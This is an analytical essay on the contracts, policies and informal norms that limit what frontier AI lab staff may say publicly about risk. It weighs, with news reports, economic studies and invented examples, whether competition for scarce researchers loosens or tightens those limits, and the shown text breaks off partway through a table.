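# What staff at frontier AI labs may say about risk, and how competition for researchers shapes it

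## What restrains staff speech, and what gives staff leverage

Frontier AI labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their staff see things that outsiders cannot, such as how a model behaved in tests before release, which safeguards failed, and whether the company kept to its own safety rules. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* (Robson, 2024) reported on an open letter from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies possess "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how adequate their protective measures are.

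Knowledge is also uneven inside a lab. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines the documents in which companies set out how they will keep catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. It distinguishes the people who implement such a framework from nearly everyone else, including customers, governments, and the company's own board, senior managers and staff with limited visibility. If a lab quietly departed from its framework, relatively few people would be in a position to notice.

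The few people who can build a frontier lab's next model depend on the lab for salary, shares, and access to models and computing hardware that exist almost nowhere else. The lab also depends on them, because they are hard to replace and its rivals would gladly hire them. People who follow the industry disagree about whether this competition loosens or tightens the limits on what staff may say. A "gag norm" is any such limit, whether a contract term, company policy or informal expectation, that discourages staff from speaking publicly about risks or about their employer.

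### Contracts, company policies and expectations

The most familiar contract term is the confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which employees promise not to disclose the company's non-public information. It usually still applies after they leave. When OpenAI (2026) published a revised whistleblowing policy in January, it wrote that it still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets. It makes an exception for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that the law protects from retaliation.

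A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. It can cover true statements, opinions and public facts, so a former employee who argues on a podcast, using only published material, that her old lab releases models too fast may well have broken such a clause without revealing any secret. The clauses also differ in how long they last and what enforces them. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a lifetime clause in the employment contracts of British DeepMind staff; Google has since dropped the part that applies after employment, but only for new hires. AIWI, a group that presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, calls OpenAI's clauses "highly restrictive" and notes that the company published its whistleblowing policy after revelations about them. A company could also back a clause by threatening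 to withhold vested equity (shares or similar units already earned through length of service) from leavers who criticise the company or refuse to sign. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote that his company never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. He did not deny that Anthropic had offered non-disparagement agreements whose existence signers had to keep secret, and he said that signers were now free to mention them.

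A non-solicitation clause bars leavers from recruiting former colleagues for a period, and a non-compete clause bars them from joining a rival for a set time. In Britain, they may spend that time on "garden leave", still employed on full pay but doing no work. According to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*, former DeepMind employees told Business Insider that people on important projects such as the Gemini models often face six months of garden leave, and senior researchers as much as a year. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports Google's defence that the terms are standard. California bans non-competes, while British courts enforce them if they are reasonable. Neither clause restricts speech directly, but both make it harder to leave, so staff have to be more careful about what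 they say while employed.

Company policies apply without staff having to sign them, and a company can change them at short notice. The policy that affects researchers most often is publication review. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), DeepMind began to require several approvals before publication and to hold some papers for six months. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds, from the same report, that researchers said the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Since the review reportedly also held back work that reflected badly on OpenAI, it seems to serve a general wish to avoid trouble, commercial or otherwise, more than a wish to protect Google from embarrassment.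 All of this rests on researchers' accounts reported second hand.

Rules about the media are blunter. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) lists "media leaks" as misconduct, alongside fraud and harassment. The policy also encourages internal disagreement and lets staff report concerns to an outside authority without warning the company first. In effect, it restricts whom staff tell more than what they say. An engineer who thinks a safeguard has failed may say so in a meeting or to the attorney general of California, but she commits misconduct if she gives the same internal details to a journalist without permission. In the European Union, the law may protect her in narrow circumstances.

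Need-to-know access also restrains speech, but without forbidding it. Only staff who need sensitive work for their jobs can see it, so most have little to disclose, and when something does leak, there are fewer suspects.

Informal expectations are harder to document because they are people's beliefs about what would happen to them if they spoke up. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's military work, told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it has dedicated reporting channels and strict rules against retaliation, and both statements could be true. AIWI says it has evidence that many employees do not know, understand or trust the policies they work under. Some had little chance to compare policies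 across companies. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* found that OpenAI had a public policy and that Anthropic had not yet published one.

Fear of punishment can also lead staff to obey contract terms that no court would enforce. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* relays a Washington Post interview in which an anonymous DeepMind employee reasoned that if the lifetime clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate. The employee was guessing at Google's motives, but a clause can frighten staff whatever its drafters intended, and few will pay a lawyer to find out whether it is enforceable.

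### What staff might want to say

These restraints limit some kinds of speech more than others, and much confusion about whether lab staff are "free to talk" comes from failing to distinguish between these kinds.

Staff are least restricted in what they say about AI risk in general. A researcher who says advanced AI might kill everyone reveals no secret and criticises no particular company, so her contract hardly limits her. She still has to consider media rules and office culture, plus publication review if she wants to make the argument in a paper. Office culture is often permissive, since industry leaders say similar things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Elon Musk, who runs a frontier lab, has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%.

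The contracts also mostly don't cover support for regulation or a slowdown. How an employer reacts to such support depends a good deal on its own position. An employee who endorses a bill her company is lobbying against has publicly contradicted the company, even if she never names it, and a manager will probably raise it with her before a lawyer does.

Non-disparagement clauses exist to prevent people from criticizing a current or former employer. They often make little difference to current lab staff, because the company can already sideline or dismiss them. They matter most for former staff, whom the company has few other ways to restrain.

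Staff who disclose internal facts, such as a failed test or a skipped review, face nearly every restraint at once, including the confidentiality agreement, the media rules, the access controls and the fear of being found out. The public most needs insiders for this kind of speech, since outsiders can form their own opinions about AI risk but cannot read a lab's test results. The law on protected disclosures mainly concerns this kind of speech.

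A single statement can combine a general view about AI, criticism of an employer and inside information. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reported both remarks, which came weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. The first is a general view about AI, while the second criticizes his employer. The second also comes close to inside information, because an Anthropic researcher is better placed than an outsider to know whether a plan exists. The number of lab employees who talk openly about extinction is therefore weak evidence of how many could safely report that their own lab had broken a promise.

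### One researcher, from offer to aftermath

An invented case shows how the restraints accumulate. Ana, a machine-learning researcher in London, has offers from two labs. The one she prefers sends a single packet containing her salary, a grant of shares, and promises of confidentiality, non-disparagement, non-competition and non-solicitation. She uses her strong bargaining position to negotiate her pay and choice of team. The speech terms seem unlikely to matter because she has no inside knowledge of the lab and no quarrel with it yet.

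Two years in, she sees a test result that worries her. About half of her shares have vested, and the rest will vest only if she stays. Because the company is private, she cannot sell even the vested shares on a stock exchange. She has to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell some of their shares on terms the company sets. She raises the result internally. Going further would put her job at risk, and that job would be even less secure in the United States. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff work at will, which means the company can dismiss them without showing cause.

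When she resigns, the lab puts her on garden leave for six months. She remains an employee bound by its policies but no longer sees its work. The lab may also offer her an exit agreement that gives her money or better treatment of her shares in return for new promises. Once the leave ends, the lab's internal policies no longer apply to her and she can work where she likes. Her confidentiality agreement continues, and so does the non-disparagement clause if it has no end date. By then, what she knows about the lab is six months old and quickly becoming outdated.

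| Stage | What binds Ana | What she could lose by speaking or refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Nothing until she signs, apart from any NDA covering the interviews | The offer |
| Employment | All her contract terms, publication review, media rules, access limits, colleagues' expectations | Her job, unvested shares, promotion, access to the work |
| Resignation and garden leave | The same contract and most policies, plus any exit agreement | Exit payments, favourable treatment of shares, a good reference |
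| The years after | Confidentiality, non-disparagement if it has no end date, non-solicitation for a time | Legal costs, the chance to sell remaining shares, future jobs at labs, friendships |

A researcher has the most bargaining power over her contract before she signs it, when she does not yet have anything to report.

### Leverage, leaving and objecting

Ana's bargaining power has two sources. One is her outside option, the best alternative she has if she leaves, here a rival's offer. The other is her replacement cost, the money and time the lab would lose if she left. Together they give her leverage, the power to obtain a concession because losing her would hurt the lab more than giving way.

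Suppose, using made-up figures, that Ana's departure would cost the lab $20 million and that refusing a request of hers would raise the chance of her leaving by ten percentage points. Refusing would then have an expected cost of $2 million, and a lab that cared only about money would grant any request that cost less. It would agree to a $500,000 pay rise, but it might not let her criticise the company weeks before a share sale if executives feared that this would reduce the proceeds by more than $2 million. Ana can therefore have a great deal of leverage over her pay and very little over her speech. Ten points may also be too high an estimate. If leaving means forfeiting unvested shares and sitting out half a year, or if the rival's contract contains the same clause, her threat to leave over a speech restriction is much weaker.

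A small elite of researchers does seem to have leverage. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written at the start of Donald Trump's second term, a venture capitalist who invests in AI reports an accomplished technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He adds that standout researchers receive $5 million or more a year and that losing staff is "potentially fatal" for a lab. The figure of 100 is one unnamed person's guess, and the essay says the number has grown. There is better evidence that these researchers can move. Fortune (2026) describes elite researchers switching between rival labs "at dizzying speed" and cites an analysis by the data company Zeki Data that shows OpenAI and Anthropic gaining talent while DeepMind loses ground.

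Staff with leverage over their own terms do not necessarily have leverage over what the lab does. Brookings concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a model she thought dangerous, because the leaders control training budgets of hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Some who resigned in frustration found that others, often with similar ideas, were ready to replace them.

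Dissatisfied employees can use their leverage by leaving, or by staying and trying to change things through complaints or proposals. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in 1970, when he described the choices facing members of a declining organisation. Google staff tried both in 2026. In April, about 600 employees signed a petition against classified military work, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had also sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, then chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but it made no progress before Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, according to Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Turner left in June. He thinks he may have made the Pentagon hesitate somewhat, but the deal went through.

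Voice carries more weight when managers believe the speaker might leave. But leaving ends a person's voice inside the company, and Hirschman worried that where leaving is easy, the people who care most will go first and those least inclined to complain will remain. Former staff can still tell outsiders why they left, but a lifetime non-disparagement clause takes away that freedom too.

Optimists about competition expect it to weaken restrictions on staff speech, because labs that silence researchers will lose them to rivals eager to hire them. Pessimists answer that competition also makes secrets more valuable and leads labs to pay staff heavily in shares, which could lose their value in a scandal. They argue that this gives labs more reason to demand silence and staff more reason to keep it.

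## The case that competition for researchers protects open talk about risk

The optimists' argument begins with how hard lab researchers are to replace. The venture capitalist writing for Brookings thinks lab staff "may be the most powerful workforce in modern history", and says executives at the labs agree in private. He argues that improving on the best existing models often takes doctoral-level training and experience with computing clusters larger than anyone has run before. A doctorate takes years, so labs cannot quickly replace the people they lose. By contrast, thousands of outsiders could fill most roles at Airbnb or Snap. Lab managers therefore tolerate behaviour that other technology companies would not.

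He gives the examples of lab staff objecting to military contracts, asking the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own employer, and signing open letters calling for whistleblower protection. Others have left to found competitors, some because they wanted a company with different values on safety. He also thinks staff are more likely than executives to worry about risk, since they hear more from critics, have less pride invested in past decisions and have less reason to put the share price above everything else.

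He is writing about staff power in general, so applying his argument to gag norms takes a further step. Besides pushing labs to drop their restrictions, competition could make staff more willing to ignore the ones that remain, because a researcher with another job waiting has less to fear from being fired.

### How scarce the talent is

Reported pay is very high, but the figures, like the $5 million in the Brookings essay, come from journalists and investors, not company accounts. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, May 2024) put the top reported packages at $10 million. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) compared salaries to those of professional athletes and described share grants that could make early employees billionaires.

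Labs respond differently when a rival bids for their staff. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match them. He said matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that his staff were staying anyway. Poaching is also one reason the labs employ so many people in recruiting and human resources, according to the venture capital firm SignalFire (2026). It calculates that these employees make up 9.2% of staff at six frontier labs, a higher share than at the large technology companies.

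The two main sources on how well each lab keeps its people are SignalFire (2025) and Zeki Data. SignalFire tracked careers across the technology industry. Its retention rates give the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Nolan reports that Zeki Data used public information to count hires and departures among 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. The yearly attrition figures in the table are calculated from SignalFire's rates, assuming that the same proportion left in each of the two years.

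| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly attrition | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The last column partly measures growth. A lab that doubles in size every year will make many hires per departure even if many people leave. Zeki estimates that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, against 27% at DeepMind. Still, DeepMind's own ratio has fallen steeply from the second quarter of 2023, when it was hiring about twelve people for each one who left.

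People who leave one frontier lab often go to another. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic, and nearly eleven times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic, than the reverse. It said this was partly to be expected, because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving team to recruit from. Nolan reports that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a day of each other.

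So this group, at least, does have outside options. The retention figures are harder to interpret. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its 2021 to 2023 hires as Anthropic did, yet it is the lab whose former staff complain of non-competes and long garden leave. Some of its people may have stayed because they were content and others because leaving was too difficult, and the retention rate doesn't distinguish between them.

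### The revolt at OpenAI

Optimists' best example of staff power comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's employees overturned a decision by their board. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. On Sunday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, promised jobs in a new research subsidiary to Altman, his cofounder Greg Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

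The directors refused at first. One person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said they were prepared to test whether staff would really quit. Meanwhile, other companies saw a chance to recruit. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who sent him a CV. Altman was back in charge on 22 November, five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

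Employees have leverage when they can find work elsewhere and are hard to replace, and the staff had both advantages to an extreme degree. All of them had been promised jobs elsewhere, so nobody had to worry about being the only one to leave. OpenAI could not have survived losing them. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern."

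The threat may have been less firm than it looked. The letter, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, said only that signatories "may choose to resign". A former employee later told Business Insider that it had been "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Wccftech, drawing on the same interviews, adds that some staff felt pressure to sign. The threat still gave staff leverage, but the 97% figure probably overstates how many would have left.

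Staff who signed also had a financial reason to support the demand. OpenAI's employees were partway through a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" if Altman did not return. If they had instead demanded the right to criticise OpenAI in public, their shares might have given them a reason to keep quiet.

The revolt was not about speech or safety either. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Lazzaro reports her accusation and the reply of two later directors, who had found him "highly forthcoming". If Toner is right, staff used their power to overrule directors who had been trying to find out about safety. The employees can hardly be blamed for not weighing a complaint that the board had not explained to them. But the episode is much better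 evidence that staff can force a lab to reverse a decision than that they will do so for the sake of candour.

### When a lab gains by dropping a gag

Whether competition for staff can loosen a gag norm depends on what the lab loses by keeping it. Take a lab that hires or retains *n* researchers a year. Let *f* be the share of them who would refuse to join, or would leave, because of the gag. Let *r* be the cost to the lab of losing one such person, and *b* the yearly value to the lab of the silence it gets. The lab gains by dropping the gag when

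*n* × *f* × *r* > *b*

The product of *n* and *f* is the number of people the gag drives away, and multiplying by *r* turns that number into money.

In an invented example, a lab tries to hire or keep 300 researchers a year, 2% of them go elsewhere because of its non-disparagement clause, and losing each one costs $10 million. The clause then costs the lab 300 × 2% × $10 million = $60 million a year. Executives should drop it if they think silence is worth $40 million a year, and keep it if they think silence is worth $100 million.

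By the same condition, the lab should drop the clause once the share of researchers who would leave over it exceeds *b* / (*n* × *r*). If silence is worth $100 million, that threshold is 3.3%, or ten people out of 300. This is the most encouraging result for the optimists, because the lab would lose by keeping the clause if more than ten researchers cared enough to leave, even if the rest were indifferent.

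Objectors' willingness to leave depends on whether other labs have the same clause. While every rival has it, *f* includes only the few who would leave the industry altogether. Once one lab publicly drops its clause, objectors elsewhere can move there, so *f* rises at all the other labs and they come under pressure to follow. The optimistic case depends on this kind of chain reaction, and on a lab willing to start it. That lab could have a small *b*, perhaps because it has little to hide or because it already presents itself to recruits as the responsible choice.

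Executives also have to guess at *b*. They can count the candidates who turned down an offer and ask them why, but they cannot observe the criticism that a clause prevented. A cautious general counsel may put a high value on avoiding one damaging interview before a share sale, and nobody can prove that estimate wrong.

### Clauses that nobody knows about

All of this assumes that researchers know what they would be signing. If they don't, *f* is zero, so the clause costs the lab nothing, however scarce researchers are, and the lab will keep it if it has even slight value. If 5% of the 300 researchers in the example had heard of the clause and 2% of those would leave over it, *f* would be 0.1% and the clause would cost the lab $3 million a year instead of $60 million.

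Labs have been able to keep *f* low without intending to deceive anyone. A clause that first appears in an exit agreement affects people the lab is no longer trying to keep, and candidates choosing between offers never see it. If signers must keep an agreement's existence secret, those who leave can't warn the people who might replace them. McCandlish did not deny that Anthropic had used agreements of this kind. Before OpenAI's strict non-disparagement agreements became a public scandal in May 2024, a candidate comparing its offer with a rival's had no easy way to take them into account.

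Gags can also hide the problems that would lead candidates to ask about gags. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) describes a study by Sockin and colleagues of changes in the laws on non-disclosure agreements. Where the law made those agreements less restrictive, employees rated their companies lower, and a larger share of their reviews mentioned words related to bullying or harassment. Before the changes, reviews had presumably given job-seekers too favourable a picture.

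Competition for researchers can therefore put pressure on labs only over the terms that people can see. These include publication rules, which researchers discuss with one another, and any whistleblowing policy that a lab has published. A candidate can also read a clause in the middle of an employment contract, but someone like Ana, with two offers and no grievance, may not think about it for long.

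### Do researchers choose labs for their safety or candour?

*f* matters only if some researchers actually choose employers partly on these grounds. The clearest individual case is Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than today's. He resigned in May 2024, saying publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic that same month to do almost the same job. Lazzaro took the move as a sign that a lab's safety record was becoming a factor in recruitment, alongside pay and access to computing hardware. Anthropic was started by people who left OpenAI in 2020 because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety.

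Anthropic hired Leike within weeks after he publicly criticised another frontier lab, so open criticism does not necessarily ruin a researcher's chances of a job elsewhere. Hiring him carried little risk for Anthropic, however, because his criticism was general and embarrassed a competitor. An employer might hesitate more over someone who had given a journalist the results of internal tests, since she could do the same again.

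The figures on staff movements are consistent with the idea that a reputation for safety attracts people, but they don't establish it. Anthropic has the best retention of the four companies in the table, and it kept its staff without matching Meta's offers. But it has also been growing very fast, and in 2026 an approaching stock market listing made its shares more attractive. A source quoted in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* said Amodei has worried that new recruits are coming for the money and not the mission. A reputation for safety is also not the same as a reputation for candour. Anthropic was attracting people from OpenAI while some of its own former staff were apparently under agreements they could not mention.

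The nearest evidence on candour itself comes from DeepMind after it tightened its publication rules. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the lab's talent flows worsened at about the same time, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for people who care about research. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

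This is only a correlation, and there are many rival explanations. The five current and former employees whom Nolan interviewed blamed cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, poor morale and the lure of shares in companies about to go public. Part of the decline may also have come before the new publication rules, since DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures was falling from a peak in 2023 and the Financial Times reported the rules only in April 2025. In addition, a scientist who resents a six-month embargo on her paper may want credit for a discovery and have no particular wish to warn the public. Her departure would push the lab to relax publication review, which would help colleagues who do want to write about risks, but it would not push the lab to drop a non-disparagement clause.

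### What happens when losing a job costs less

Staff with good alternatives may break a lab's rules even if the lab refuses to relax them. Nobody has run an experiment on this with AI researchers, but economists have studied ordinary workers when how much they stood to lose by losing their jobs changed for reasons unrelated to their employer.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied sharp increases in unemployment insurance, the payments that American workers can claim after losing a job. These increases make dismissal hurt less without changing the workplace itself. After them, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator about the facilities where they worked. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints seem to have been about real problems. The effect was concentrated in companies with weak employee relations, internal controls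 and monitoring, where the researchers judged retaliation to be more likely. One would expect this pattern if fear had been keeping workers quiet.

*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, another version of the study, estimates in its abstract that complaints would rise by 36.9% if a law completely eliminated job losses for whistleblowers. This figure is extrapolated from the benefit increases, which made losing a job less costly but far from free. The rise would be substantial, but the estimate also implies that job loss is far from the only thing that keeps workers quiet, and it leaves open how many would still say nothing.

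Dahl and Knepper tested the same mechanism in the other direction, using sexual harassment complaints to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They reasoned that when losing a job costs workers more, victims with weaker or less severe cases will stay silent, so a larger share of the complaints filed will have merit. In 2013 North Carolina cut its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and the maximum claim period from 26 weeks to 20. The share of harassment complaints with merit then rose by seven percentage points, an increase of more than 30% relative to comparison states. This indirect measure of silence depends on the assumption that the harassment itself did not become more severe when benefits fell.

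Both studies support the optimists on the direction of the effect, but applying them to a researcher who earns millions takes care. An extra $100 a week in benefits would make no difference to her, but a rival's offer might replace her whole salary, and if she has sold some shares, she could live for years without working. On that reasoning, competition should make her bolder than any unemployment benefit could make a factory worker.

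But a job offer, unlike unemployment insurance, depends on whether the future employer approves of what the worker reported. For a researcher thinking of going public, the offers that matter are those she would get once she was known to have talked, and all the labs that might hire her have secrets of their own. She may also lose things that a new salary would not replace, such as unvested shares, a project she has spent years on or the goodwill of friends. The workers in both studies also took specific complaints to an agency set up to receive them. Much of what lab staff want to say concerns dangers that involve no breach of existing rules, and they often want to say it to the public. The studies make it more plausible that secure researchers speak more freely, but the 36.9% figure should not be applied to them.

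### Whether staff would spend their leverage on speech

Even employees with a lot of bargaining power might use it to get things other than freedom to speak publicly. According to Axios's account of the 2026 talent market, top researchers say that besides pay they want access to computing power, influence over what the lab builds and freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach. Axios's list doesn't include freedom to speak publicly. Some researchers also expect their bargaining power to fade as AI takes over more of the work, which gives them a reason to take money now.

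Individual negotiation also favours pay over freedom to speak, because a pay rise benefits only the person who negotiates it, while removing a gag clause benefits everyone at the lab and many people outside it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 300 researchers values the freedom to criticise the lab at $20,000 a year, or $6 million in total. A researcher who can win only one concession will sensibly ask for a $50,000 rise instead, and if all 300 do the same, the clause remains. A star researcher who does care about speech can unintentionally make things worse for the others by negotiating a private exemption, which lets the lab keep her while giving up very little and leaving her colleagues' contracts unchanged.

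Optimists have a fair answer to part of this. Staff do not always have to choose between pay and freedom to speak, because a lab may lose little by removing a clause that restricts speech, and another million dollars matters less to someone who already has ten million. The Brookings essay relies partly on the belief that lab staff are unusually willing to make sacrifices for their values. Staff can also bargain together, which solves the problem of each person leaving the effort to others. They have already signed joint letters, and the essay suggests adding an elected staff representative to the board or creating a formal council that executives must consult.

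The OpenAI revolt showed that almost an entire workforce can coordinate within three days. But its members shared an emergency and a financial interest, and Microsoft had promised to hire them. None of these conditions applies to a non-disparagement clause that might matter to a few of them years later. The objection seems right about how researchers bargain individually. They could still make collective demands about what they may say, but these will probably follow a particular event, such as a clause coming to light or a colleague being punished.

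### Star researchers and safety staff

Another difficulty is that the people with the most leverage may not be those with the most to report. Amodei complained that Zuckerberg's personal offers singled out a few people among many of equal talent. Staff who run safety tests or check whether a lab follows its own rules may know more about its failures than a famous model designer does, yet be easier to replace or less commercially urgent to replace.

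In the condition, *r* has to be the cost of losing the particular people who would leave over the gag. In the earlier example, six people left at a cost of $10 million each. If all six are safety researchers whose loss executives value at $2 million each, the gag costs the lab only $12 million. If they are stars worth $50 million each, it costs $300 million. A lab that values silence at $100 million would keep the gag in the first case and drop it in the second, even though six people leave in both.

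The superalignment team's history supports the objection. OpenAI had presented the team as vital but never gave it the resources it had promised, as Fortune reported at the time and Lazzaro recalls. The team lasted less than a year. Its other leader was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, who was about as eminent as a researcher can be and had a seat on the board. Yet after helping to dismiss Altman in November 2023, even he gave in to growing pressure from staff, apologised and signed their letter.

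However, a star researcher can also work on safety, as Sutskever did. Leike's quick move to Anthropic suggests that prominent safety researchers have good options elsewhere too. People also follow colleagues they respect. Two researchers who worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic shortly after he did, and Hurd describes leavers who start companies "bringing some of their friends with them." A lab could therefore have much more reason to keep a safety researcher if it believed that its best engineers admired her enough to leave with her. OpenAI's executives either did not believe that engineers would follow the superalignment team or were prepared to take the risk.

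## The case that competition for researchers keeps staff quiet

Pessimists can accept the optimists' claim that a lab gains by dropping a gag when *n* × *f* × *r* > *b*. They agree that competition makes *r*, the harm to a lab of losing one researcher, very large. But they think competition also raises *b* by making secrecy more valuable, and lowers *f* by giving researchers reasons not to leave over a gag.

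In the earlier example, a non-disparagement clause drove away 2% of a lab's 300 researchers and cost it $60 million a year. Suppose competition doubles the cost of losing a researcher to $20 million, but large share grants and worries about future jobs reduce the share who leave over the clause to 0.5%. The clause now costs the lab 300 × 0.5% × $20 million = $30 million a year, half as much as before.

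### Shares that staff can lose or cannot sell

Labs compete for researchers largely by offering them shares. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of almost $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent recruits.

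Like Ana, an employee who leaves a private lab forfeits her unvested shares and needs the company's permission to sell the rest. A sufficiently damaging disclosure also lowers the value of the shares she keeps.

Competition has made forfeiture somewhat less of a threat to new recruits. Technology companies commonly make new staff wait a year before any shares vest, a rule known as a cliff. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and xAI made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI abolished the cliff altogether in December, reportedly to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before receiving any shares (Nusca, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, 2025). The company was probably thinking of ambitious projects rather than public criticism,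 but someone dismissed after three months now leaves with some shares. The change helps a researcher in her second year less, because she has already passed any cliff and most of her grant has yet to vest.

OpenAI is private, so its staff depend on tender offers to turn vested shares into cash. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 people sold the maximum. In August 2026 OpenAI used its own money to buy back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, Walter (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Aktie*. Outside investors had bought the shares in the previous two tenders.

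Both sales were open to former employees, so OpenAI does not shut people out simply for leaving. But someone who leaves cannot know whether there will be another sale or on what conditions. Staff also have reason to take the risk seriously, because OpenAI once threatened in its exit papers to cancel even vested equity.

Anthropic's listing changes this. Its employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must sell through a 10b5-1 plan, which sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American regulators require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. The prospectus also restricts when former employees may sell, in stages that run well into 2027, according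 to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

Once those restrictions end, a former employee can sell her shares on the open market without the company's agreement, which removes one reason for her to keep quiet. A current researcher who discovers a serious safety failure is in a harder position, because she cannot sell her shares quickly and would have to go public while she still owned most of them.

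Equity is probably a weaker reason for silence at Google DeepMind, because its staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's listed parent, whose share price also depends on many other businesses. But DeepMind's British staff complain of a lifetime non-disparagement clause, so equity can't be the whole explanation for silence. A lab that can't rely on equity has other ways to restrain staff, such as this kind of clause.

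### Leaving after 18 months

Ben, a hypothetical researcher, joins a private lab with an $8 million share grant that vests in equal monthly parts over four years. After 18 months the share price has doubled, so the whole grant is worth $16 million. He has earned 18/48 of it, or $6 million, and will forfeit the other $10 million if he leaves. Doubling is a modest assumption for this industry. Walter reports that OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in November 2024 and $852 billion in March 2026, although its share price rose proportionally less because it issued new shares.

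A rival now offers Ben $10 million in new shares, vesting over the 30 months that remained on his old grant. If he moves quietly, he loses nothing. But he also wants to publish an essay criticising his old lab's safety testing. The table gives invented estimates of what the essay might cost him.

| What Ben could lose | Value | Risk from publishing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's offer | $10 million | 25% chance that the rival withdraws it | $2.5 million |
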